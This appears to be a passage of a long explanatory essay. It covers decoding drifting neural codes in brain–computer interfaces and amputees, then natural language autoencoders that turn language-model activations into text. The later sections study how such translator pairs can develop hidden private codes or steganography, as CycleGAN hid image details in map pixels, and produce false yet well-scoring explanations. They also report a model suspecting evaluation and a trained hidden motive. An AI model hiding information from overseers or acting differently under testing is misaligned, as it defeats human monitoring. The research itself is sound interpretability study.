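People who decode brain activity have had to deal with outdated readings for years, because a brain changes all the time and nobody can save a copy of it as it was last month. Language model developers, by contrast, retrain a model on a known date and can keep the old version for comparison.

The practical need comes from *brain–computer interfaces*, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands, usually for people with paralysis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man who used an implant to control the pointer on his own computer for about two hours a day. Setting up such a device requires *calibration*, in which the user attempts movements towards known targets while a program records the activity and fits a decoder to it. Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised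 Adaptation of Brain-Machine Interface Decoders*, pointed out that repeating calibration interrupts the person's use of the device, and that performance may keep falling until the next session.

Nobody designed the brain's code, so the labels come from the decoder's calibration. If a pattern of activity accompanied attempts to move right on the day the decoder was fitted, the decoder treats that pattern as "right" from then on. The decoder can fail weeks later even if the user's brain is working as well as before.

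### The same maze with different cells

In a 2017 experiment by Driscoll and colleagues, mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. A pattern of dots on the walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The next stretch had the same grey stripes on every run, so the mice had to remember the pattern until they reached the junction. They trained for four to eight weeks before the recordings began, and their behaviour then stayed steady.

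Meanwhile, a microscope recorded hundreds of cells in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation and planning movements. On any one day, many cells were each active at a particular place in the maze, and together they covered its whole length. Over the following weeks, some cells changed their preferred place, some stopped responding to place and others started. Of the cells with a strong preference, 60% had changed it within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, but there were always enough other cells to cover the maze. Neuroscientists call this change in the cells' activity *representational drift*.

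Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used these recordings to test how drift affects a linear decoder. A decoder fitted and tested on the same day misjudged the mouse's position by 47 cm on average, in a maze 4.5 m long where guessing would have been off by about 1.5 m. When they applied one day's decoder to other days, the error grew with the number of days in between. About ten well-chosen cells were enough to decode position on a given day, but no more than 1% of cells stayed among the most useful tenth throughout, so the best cells for a decoder to rely on one day did not stay the best for long.

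Rule and colleagues then fitted a single decoder to all of a mouse's sessions, seven to ten over one to two weeks. It was only slightly less accurate than a separate decoder fitted to each day. However, nobody could have fitted it on the first day, because it needs recordings from the later sessions.

In one mouse, a decoder that kept learning had an average error of 47 cm, within 3% of the error of the decoder fitted to all sessions. It started with weights fitted to two sessions and then adjusted them by roughly 10% a day, using the mouse's true position as feedback. When Rule and colleagues simulated cells that drifted at random, the weights had to change by 93% a day to reach the same accuracy, so the real drift was far easier to follow than random drift.

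### Why drift may leave the brain's own readers unharmed

Some changes in activity make no difference to a linear reader. Suppose a reader estimates position by adding the activity of two cells and multiplying by 10 cm. If the activities are 6 and 4, the estimate is 100 cm. If they are 3 and 7 a week later, the estimate is still 100 cm, although both cells have changed. If they are 3 and 4, the estimate falls to 70 cm. Changes that do not affect the estimate lie in the reader's *null space*. They satisfy m · Δz = 0, where m is the list of weights and Δz is the list of changes in activity. With 100 cells and one quantity to estimate, 99 of the 100 independent directions of change have no effect on the estimate.

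Drift may therefore come from random changes in the connections between cells, which move the brain among many equally good solutions. The mouse recordings partly support this. Rule and colleagues measured how far drift lined up with particular directions of change, on a scale where 0 is the average for random drift and 1 is perfect alignment. Drift scored 0.36 for the directions in which activity varied between runs through the same part of the maze, which a good reader would give little weight anyway. But it also scored 0.15 for the directions that carry position, where random drift would rarely score above 0.07. Some of the drift was thus outside the null space, and Rule and colleagues concluded that it would eventually ruin any reader with fixed weights.

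Drift might also come from learning that never stops. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a network whose reader learned to produce a target signal and sent feedback to the network. As the reader's weights changed, the feedback changed the network's activity, even though the connections within the network stayed fixed. The reader's own learning therefore caused the drift, which it followed by tracking the main patterns in which the cells varied together. However, the reader learns from an explicit error signal, and Godin and Thivierge don't claim that real connections between cells follow their learning rule.

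Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that neural activity can drift without any change in the connections between cells, because each cell's *excitability*, or how easily it fires, drifts. In their simulated network of six cells, each cell responds most to one direction and inhibits its neighbours. If one cell becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and their preferred directions shift towards the one it used to cover. They shift further if it falls silent. A decoder with fixed weights can still reconstruct the input with only slightly larger errors.

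In a simulated network of 2,592 cells, small daily changes in excitability produced about as much drift as experiments have found in several brain areas. A decoder fitted to one day's activity did poorly on other days because its weights depended on which cells were excitable that day. The network's own fixed reader worked as well as before. If real brains work this way, the code stays the same for the part of the brain that uses it.

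If the connections are fixed, as this explanation holds, a cell's preferred direction can shift only so far, so most changes should be small however long the experiment lasts. If the connections drift instead, the changes should eventually spread evenly over all directions. Haimerl and Machens cite recordings from monkey motor cortex and mouse visual cortex that look like the first pattern. Their view is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that drift eventually makes every fixed reader fail, but Rule and colleagues could follow only 101 to 146 cells across all the sessions they compared. A fixed reader with thousands of inputs might do better than any decoder fitted to so few.

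### Telling a change in the world from a change in the inputs

If some brain cells do have to adjust how they decode other cells' activity, they face the same problem as a researcher interpreting that activity, but with less information. A researcher can check where the mouse is, but a group of cells deep in the brain receives only other cells' activity. Unusual activity could mean that the world has changed or that the cells that respond to it have changed.

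In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) modelled cells that each respond most to one direction, called the cell's tuning. They worked out how well a reader could decode direction if it had every cell's tuning on the first day but never received the true direction again. The reader can still infer how tunings change, because cells with similar tunings tend to be active together. If cell A used to be active with B and is now active with C, A's tuning has probably moved towards C's.

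This method can't reveal a change that all the cells share. If every tuning turned by 30°, the same cells would still be active together. The reader therefore also needs a memory of yesterday's tunings and an expectation of how much they change overnight. Each day it chooses the tunings θ that maximise

log g(X, θ) + the sum of log f(θᵢ, θᵢ′) over all cells i

Here X is the day's activity, g is how probable that activity is if the tunings are θ, θᵢ′ is the previous day's estimate of cell i's tuning, and f is how probable a change from θᵢ′ to θᵢ is in one day.

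Micou and O'Leary compared gradual drift, in which every cell's tuning moves slightly each day, with sudden drift, in which a few cells jump to new tunings while most stay the same. Both would ruin a fixed reader equally fast. The adjusting reader followed sudden drift much better, because small shifts are hard to distinguish from noise. A jump in only a few cells is also harder to attribute to a change in the world, which should affect all the cells that respond to the same thing. The reader needed more cells or slower drift to follow gradual drift equally well.

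They then looked for jumps in the mouse parietal recordings and a visual cortex dataset, and found more than gradual random drift would produce. For instance, one parietal cell's preferred location in the maze shifted abruptly from one stable place to another. Such jumps would help a reader adjust to the changing code, but finding them doesn't show that any part of the brain uses them. They also seem hard to reconcile with Haimerl and Machens's expectation that tunings change smoothly. Because g depends on how often each direction normally occurs, a lasting change in the animal's surroundings could still cause this reader to make errors.

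### Realigning a brain–computer interface

The most detailed human record comes from T5, a man in his sixties with a spinal cord injury, who moved a cursor by attempting to move his hand. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (2025), Wilson, Stein and colleagues analysed 73 of his sessions spanning five years. Two grids of 96 electrodes recorded from the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand.

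The accuracy measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a decoder that always gives the average, and negative for anything worse. The median R² was 0.39 within a session and 0.21 when the decoder was one to two weeks old. Part of this loss may come from the electrodes rather than the brain's code, because electrodes move and wear out, so the same channel can pick up different cells.

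A shift in the average activity is easy to repair, as with the old probes in retrained language models. In one example, subtracting the new average raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. Subtracting the average doesn't help when the channels' preferred directions have changed. In another example, an old decoder had an R² of −0.016 even after this correction, while a new decoder reached 0.53.

One way to repair the second kind of change without asking the user to recalibrate is *factor analysis stabilisation*:

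1. On a reference day, the program looks for a few patterns in which the channels vary together. With 192 channels, it might describe each moment by ten numbers, one for how strongly each pattern is present. It fits the decoder to these numbers while the user attempts known movements.
2. On a new day, the program finds the main patterns again, this time without knowing what the user is trying to do.
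3. It turns the new patterns to match the old ones as closely as possible. If E₁ and E₂ are tables of how much each channel contributes to each pattern on the two days, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that makes E₂Q closest to E₁.
4. It applies the same turn to the new day's activity and passes the result to the old decoder, whose weights stay the same.

Step 3 cannot use matched pairs of states, as the alignment maps for language models do, because researchers cannot record how last month's brain would have represented today's intention. Newer methods replace this step with neural networks. One, ADAN, makes the new activity as hard as possible to distinguish from the old, and another, NoMAD, matches how activity changes from moment to moment.

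### What the matching assumes

All these methods assume that the overall pattern of activity persists when individual channels change. Matching the shape of that pattern also assumes that the user does similar things on both days. If someone practised reaching in every direction on the reference day and spends today scrolling down a page, the program may treat the change in behaviour as a change in the neural code.

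The shape must also be lopsided enough to fit in only one way. Suppose the user reaches for eight targets in a circle and the activity for them forms an even ring. If the program turns the ring by 45°, the ring still fits perfectly, but every direction has its neighbour's label, as in the shifted wind device. A few channels that have kept their preferences can prevent this. Wilson and colleagues think a lack of such channels explains why factor analysis stabilisation often failed for T5.

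Knowing which target goes with which activity removes most of this ambiguity. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven sets of recordings from monkeys that reached for targets, pressed with the wrist or followed a moving dot with their eyes. The program matches new activity to old separately for each target direction, then uses the old decoder unchanged.

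| Method | Needs the target directions | Mean R² | R² below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match each direction separately | Yes | 0.476 | 6.8% |
| Match all the activity at once | No | 0.257 | 41.6% |
| No realignment | No | 0.265 | 41.9% |
| NoMAD | No | 0.089 | 48.9% |
| ADAN | No | −0.029 | 47.9% |
| Factor analysis stabilisation | No | −0.101 | 53.2% |

The first three rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same underlying model. Matching all the activity at once was no better on average than doing nothing, while matching by direction nearly doubled the score. The last three rows are less certain because Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. NoMAD slightly outperformed their method on one of the wrist tasks, and *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023) reported good results without target directions,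 even when monkeys reached for targets at random positions. Scores also varied widely between data sets, with the new method averaging about 0.85 on one reaching task and 0.09 on another.

Someone writing an email doesn't state a target direction before each movement, so Wilson and colleagues use a program to infer the target. It divides the screen into a grid and estimates from the cursor's path which square the user was probably heading for, along with a level of confidence. It then retrains the decoder on these estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. The method assumes that the user is trying to get somewhere, much as Davidson's charitable interpreter starts by presuming that a person's behaviour makes sense.

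Researchers compared factor analysis stabilisation with guessing the user's targets in a simulation of 60 days of drift. The simulated user took 1.54 seconds to reach a target with a new decoder fitted to known targets every day, and 9.57 seconds with the first day's decoder. Neither method helped much when it had to correct for all 60 days in one step. Both worked better when updated daily. Daily guessing took 1.50 seconds, about the same as using known targets, while daily stabilisation took roughly twice as long and sometimes left the cursor uncontrollable.

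Daily stabilisation does worse because its errors add up. The program matches each day to the day before and combines the rotations. If each match is wrong by 5° in a random direction, the typical total error after 60 days is about 39°, and the procedure includes no check that would detect it. Guessing the targets can correct earlier errors because the user sees the cursor go off course and steers it back. As long as the cursor eventually reaches the target, its path shows where the user wanted to go.

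T5 then used the guessing method for a month without recalibration to known targets, and it consistently beat both stabilisation and a fixed decoder. This result comes from one person. With the fixed decoder, he needed 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 seconds on day 28, so his neural activity had probably moved back towards its original pattern.

A program may also be able to detect when it needs recalibration. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (2024) reports on two people who used fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days. A measure of how far their neural activity had changed, calculated without using information about what they intended, correlated with their cursor performance at 0.93 and 0.72.

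### A hand area without a hand

An interpreter can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a code has changed when it hasn't. The clearest example concerns the brain after someone loses an arm.

The primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand between the lips and the feet. Studies of monkeys in 1984 and 1991 reported that when a part of the body stopped sending signals, its area of the map began to respond to parts next to it on the map, such as the face. Brain scans of human amputees seemed to show the same change, and a 1995 study linked it to pain in the missing limb. On this account, activity in the former hand area comes to represent the face.

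The later evidence was mixed. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (2015) found that lip activity was on average 7.8 mm closer to the feet area, and so towards the hand area, on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand than on the other side. *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* (2022) found no significant shift in adult amputees, but its evidence on how much of the hand area lip activity occupied was inconclusive.

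These human studies were *cross-sectional*, meaning that they compared amputees with other people, or one side of the brain with the other, after the amputation. They had no earlier scans. Body maps differ from person to person, so in a small group an unusual map may have existed before the amputation.

For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) spent seven years recruiting people who were about to lose an arm. Three completed the study. Each had two scans before the operation and more scans three and six months after it. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation they tapped the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel and move. The muscles in the remaining part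 of the arm contracted as they did this, and imagined movements produced different brain activity, so they weren't just imagining the taps.

Schone and colleagues trained a decoder on brain scans from before amputation to tell which of two fingers a person was moving. They then applied it to the phantom fingers, where guessing would be right half the time. At each person's last scan, the decoder was right about 90% of the time for the person scanned a year and a half after amputation, 89% for the one scanned after six months and 67% for the one scanned after five years. This last person had poor control of the hand even before losing it, and the decoder had worked less well from the start. Lip activity didn't spread into the hand area in any of the three.

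Schone and colleagues also showed how the impression of a takeover can arise. Many earlier studies used a *winner-takes-all* map, which assigns each spot in the cortex to the body part that activates it most. Suppose a spot in the hand area has a response of 10 to finger movements, 2 to lip movements and 1 to foot movements. Before the operation, the map assigns it to the hand. Afterwards, a researcher who assumes the hand is gone tests only the lips and feet, so the map assigns the spot to the lips, even though none of its responses has changed. When they left the phantom hand out of their own data, their maps showed the same false takeover. The monkey studies were especially prone to this mistake because a monkey can't report a phantom hand or move it on request.

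The decoder shows only what the activity correlates with, but earlier studies give evidence of how the rest of the brain uses it. Stimulating the cortex, or the nerves that once served the hand, made amputees feel the missing hand. The activity therefore still has its old effect, as well as its old relation to attempted finger movements. Under the old code, it still correctly signals that the person is trying to move a finger, but the feeling of a hand is now an error because the hand is gone.

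Three people are too few to establish that no adult brain reorganises after an amputation, and some researchers think that the old map can persist alongside some takeover. In two of the three, the finger patterns were less distinct at the last scan than before the operation. This may only reflect the longer gap between scans, but the comparison group of 16 people with both hands was followed for just six months, so we can't tell from it how much the patterns normally change over five years. The lips do seem to take over in people born without a hand. The 2022 study found this remapping in them, but not in people who had lost a hand as adults.

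## Translators trained to put internal activity into words

The brain decoders could only choose among outputs that researchers had defined, such as cursor directions or fingers. An interpreter who doesn't know what to look for might prefer a decoder that describes in English whatever a state contains. A language model can learn to write such descriptions, but then the decoder is a learned system too. Its words may come to mean something other than what they mean in English, even if the system under study hasn't changed.

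### From activation to text and back

In May 2026 Anthropic published a decoder of this kind called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it, and here the compressed form is text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, an NLA involves three copies of one language model:

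1. The *target model* is the one the interpreter wants to understand. It reads some text, and a program records its activations at one layer for one token.
2. The *verbaliser* receives these activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, called the explanation.
3. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and computes a list of activations from it.

The weights of the target model stay fixed. The other two learn together to reduce the average of

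‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is what the reconstructor computes from it. The reconstructor learns from pairs of explanations and original activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which smaller errors earn higher rewards.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The natural language autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of that baseline.

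### Why a false explanation can score well

The verbaliser and the reconstructor can swap the meanings of two words without penalty, just as the speaker and listener could in the referential games. If the verbaliser writes "dogs" for cats and "cats" for dogs, the reconstructor learns the same swap, but anyone who reads the text as English will mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

The training also doesn't discourage false claims that the reconstructor ignores. If an explanation adds that the text about cats dates from 1987, and the reconstructor doesn't use dates, the invented date takes up space but doesn't make the reconstruction worse. A false claim in an explanation may therefore be part of a private code or may just be padding. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the explanation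 contains enough information to identify the activation. An explanation can do that and still describe the activation wrongly.

### Details hidden in a map

A similar objective had already produced a private code in CycleGAN, an image translator. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and a second turned the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded the pair for restoring the original, and two other networks penalised images that didn't look like real maps or photographs.

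The restored photographs were more accurate than the maps should have allowed. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof perfectly, although that area of the map looked solid grey. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to restore a particular one. The first network had encoded the missing details in faint, fine-grained variations in the map's pixels, which became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the contrast.

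To study the code, the researchers added random noise to the map. Noise of only about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the restoration. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine variation rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

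The penalty for unrealistic maps didn't prevent this, because the maps still looked realistic. A verbaliser could do the same with synonyms, word order or invented details instead of faint pixels. As in the noise test, researchers could look for such a code by changing features that shouldn't matter to a human reader and checking whether the rebuilding fails.

### What keeps the explanations readable

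In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. To avoid this, the team now trains the verbaliser and reconstructor on examples first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and describes the features a language model would probably be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activations from the descriptions. This initial training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

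The joint training that follows adds a KL-divergence penalty, which normally keeps a model's word choice close to its starting point. Explanations are also shorter than 500 tokens, so the verbaliser can't copy out a long input. Even so, the writing got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to a private code, though they haven't seen this happen since they introduced the preparation.

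The preparation makes the text readable but also influences its claims. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained two NLAs for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's ordinary descriptions. For the other, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. An advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, became a text about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages.

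| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two translators rebuilt activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. Joint training made the first less accurate, but it did remove text that was useless for rebuilding. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 training steps.

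They suggest two reasons why false explanations can work. The first is that a few true details may carry most of the information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, the one about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may follow a pattern the reconstructor has learned, which would make them a private code.

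### What the explanations get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five kinds of test to measure how accurately the explanations revealed known facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

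They also had another model extract claims about the input text and check them. According to the false-start study, the Opus 4.6 NLA got 64% of its claims about themes right, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. For instance, it named a historical source that a passage on Korean history never mentioned, and for a rhyme about a carrot, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic advises looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods.

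The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, yet its claims were far more accurate. The models and graders differ, but this is further evidence that FVE is a poor predictor of accuracy.

The strongest evidence for the NLA comes from predictions that researchers could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model switched to it. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the replies, and they then found such examples.

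In another test, an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

Claims about what a model privately believes are harder to check. Judging by the explanations, Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the benchmark figure, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered it as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA can detect such suspicions but warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

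They name other limits too. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words. And because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, running it over a long transcript takes too much compute.

### Rewording, translating and changing the reader

If an explanation's exact wording carries a private code, rewording it should spoil the reconstruction, as noise did for CycleGAN. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but these edits also remove content.

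In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 60 conversations, using a model that was not part of the NLA to reword the explanations. Damage was the angle by which a change to the explanation moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of the angle between the original rebuilt activation and one rebuilt from another conversation's explanation. Rewording typically did 2.1% damage, while shuffling all the words did 15.2%.

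Denamganaï takes this to mean that any private convention concerns word order. But order matters in ordinary English, so a reconstructor that read English perfectly would also do worse on shuffled words. About one rewording in 20 did more than 25% damage even though its meaning seemed unchanged, and Denamganaï couldn't predict from the text which ones. The rewording model was also closely related to the verbaliser, so the two may use language in some of the same ways.

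A code made of whole claims would pass all these tests. Suppose an NLA always describes legal contracts as recipes. Changing "a recipe" to "cooking instructions", or translating it into French, preserves the false claim, and a reconstructor that processes English well could use any of the versions. If reconstruction still works after these changes, the information probably isn't in the exact words, but the claims may still be false.

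Replacing the reconstructor can reveal this kind of code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on templated stories and marketplace scenes, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Dingeto then gave the same explanations to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. For the details that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained effective.

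One of the codes used a detail that hadn't yet appeared in the text when the program recorded the activation, so the explanation couldn't have been reporting it. (Dingeto's remedy, decodability supervision, changes the target model instead of the NLA.)

These were small artificial cases, and a large NLA that starts from ordinary descriptions may behave differently. The same swap could help explain the false-start result. If the ordinary NLA's reconstructor can rebuild activations from the false explanations, it is probably using the scraps of true information in them. If only the original reconstructor can, the pair has a private code. Passing the test would still be weaker evidence than failing it, because two reconstructors may have learned the same false convention from similar examples.

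### Changing one claim

An interpreter can also change a single claim and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. Dingeto did this for 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released Qwen NLA and found that only about 2% noticeably affected the result. Paraphrasing the text did little damage to the rebuilt activations, but masking its content words made them much worse, so rebuilding depended mostly on the text's general subject. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In one check, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain.

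Many of the details may be false because the activation never contained them. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as well as they recovered the general subject.

Denamganaï tested whether each explanation led to a rebuilt activation closer to the true one than a rival explanation did. It did so in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. When the rival differed in only one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original did so only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could be chance. The table shows how much each kind of change increased the error, measured as an angle.

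| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording with the same meaning | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86° |

True text in new words therefore did about 30 times as much damage as a false claim in nearly the same words. A false claim does little damage because the rebuilt activation is already about 22° from the true one, and changing one word moves it by only 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. The total error becomes about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°. If the existing error were only 1°, the same change would increase it to about 1.9°, so a much better reconstructor might make single false claims detectable.

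The 60.2% may also understate what the reconstructor can detect, because Denamganaï assumes the verbaliser's original claims are true. Suppose only three in ten are, and the reconstructor does no better than chance when both versions are false. In the remaining cases, it would have to prefer the true version 84% of the time to reach 60.2% overall. Checking the original claims against the conversations first would show whether the figure is too low.

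None of these tests involves the target model's behaviour. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation at the end of the line referred to a rabbit, and the model usually completed the rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's own activation:

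h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". By their estimate, the method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd numbers more common than a random change to the activation did. This is better evidence, because the edit didn't name the desired answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team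 couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Even a perfect success rate would leave some doubt about the original claim. The reconstructor started as a copy of the target model's lower layers, so it probably linked "mouse" with suitable activations from the beginning. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other might give a working "mouse" direction even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". An experimenter could check this by editing a claim known to be false, such as the one about the white jacket. If such edits changed the model's output just as reliably, their success would be weak evidence that an explanation is true.

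### Languages that networks invent

Denamganaï analyses an NLA as a communication game in which the verbaliser is the speaker and the reconstructor is the listener. Networks can invent their own language for such a game, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did. A translator for an invented language has no old labels to discard, but it still needs a standard for deciding when a message and an English phrase mean the same thing.

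Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed comparing what each would lead a listener to believe. In one of their games, two cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other, and the networks driving them exchanged lists of numbers. The experimenter records the situations in which the networks send each message, and the situations in which human players use each phrase. If x is the speaker's situation and z is a message, a listener should believe

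p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / p(z)

The best translation of a message is the phrase that produces the belief closest to the one the message produces, measured by average KL divergence over the situations where the message occurs.

A translator that matches beliefs can choose a different word from one that matches actions. Suppose a triangle and a hexagon are large, an octagon is small, and the listener must pull the lever for the shape's size. The speaker has a word for each shape, but the listener has only "few sides" for the triangle and "many sides" for the other two. When the speaker says "hexagon", the translator must choose "few sides", which is false, to get the listener to pull the right lever. "Many sides" would give the listener a truer belief but leave the listener guessing between large and small.

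Andreas and colleagues chose translations that give the listener truer beliefs, because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that such translation lowers the average reward by at most √(2D) if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average KL divergence is at most D, and the listener always acts on its best estimate. For a D of 0.02, the limit is 0.2. In the hexagon example, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and the limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

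NLA training rewards only the rebuilding of an activation, so it matches neither beliefs nor actions. An interpreter could still compare beliefs for claims about the input text, because the situations in which the verbaliser makes each claim are on record. This wouldn't work for claims about the model's plans, because nobody has an independent record of those plans.

UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a more direct attempt at translation. A speaker network saw five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sent 12 numbers to a listener network. The listener judged whether each object had been selected, and was right 99.56% of the time. A third network learned from more than a million examples to translate the messages into rules, but it got the whole rule right only 38.17% of the time.

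Some translations gave a different rule that selected the same objects as the correct one, and counting these as correct raised the score to 43.24%. Only 61% of the translations were well-formed rules, and among those the score was 70.81%. UniReps concludes that translation is feasible and that the translator's main difficulty was putting its words together. But the 70.81% figure divides the same number of successes by fewer attempts, and the messages that produced well-formed rules may have been easier to translate.

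The messages may also never have stood for rules. After subtracting the average message, UniReps found an average similarity of only 0.246 between two messages for the same rule, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The speaker might have been describing the selected objects, which would be enough for the listener. A translator that has to answer with a rule would then often be wrong, even if the speaker's code were completely regular.

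## How much freedom a decoder can have before its reading proves nothing

Most of the changed codes described so far were found when someone abandoned an old decoder and fitted a new one. But if an interpreter may choose any decoder, some decoder will give the right reading for every state, so any faulty system could pass for one that works perfectly in a code nobody has learned yet.

The wind device's faulty producer sets the right state 70% of the time. But an interpreter could note the time of each reading and write a decoder with a separate line for each occasion, such as "state E at 3:15 on Tuesday means north", so that the device never counts as wrong.

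Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to the "triviality arguments" that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made against loose definitions of computation. An ordinary object such as a rock passes through a series of physical states, and anyone can pair each state with the next step of a program. If such a pairing were enough to run a program, the rock would run every program.

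### Counting a decoder's choices

A decoder that gives four states four different names can use any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 tables, and picking one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. With ten digits there are 3,628,800 tables, and picking one takes about 21.8 bits. A decoder with a separate entry for every occasion picks one of four directions each time, which takes 2 bits per occasion, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 occasions.

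Suppose the states are random and carry no information about the wind. Any one table then has a one-in-four chance of being right on each occasion, so the chance that at least one of the 24 tables is right on all n occasions is at most 24/4ⁿ. For ten occasions, that is about 1 in 44,000. More generally, the chance that a decoder with b bits of choice fits n random occasions perfectly is at most 2^(b − 2n). If the decoder has a separate entry for each occasion, b equals 2n and the limit is 1. A perfect fit is then certain before the interpreter looks at the device, so it is no evidence that the states carry information about the wind.

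Testing the decoder on cases held out of the fitting, as with the relabelled digits, shows the same difference without any counting. If the states were random, a table that the interpreter had already fixed would get at least eight of ten new occasions right only about once in 2,400 attempts. A decoder with a separate entry for each occasion has no entry for a new one, so it can do no better than chance.

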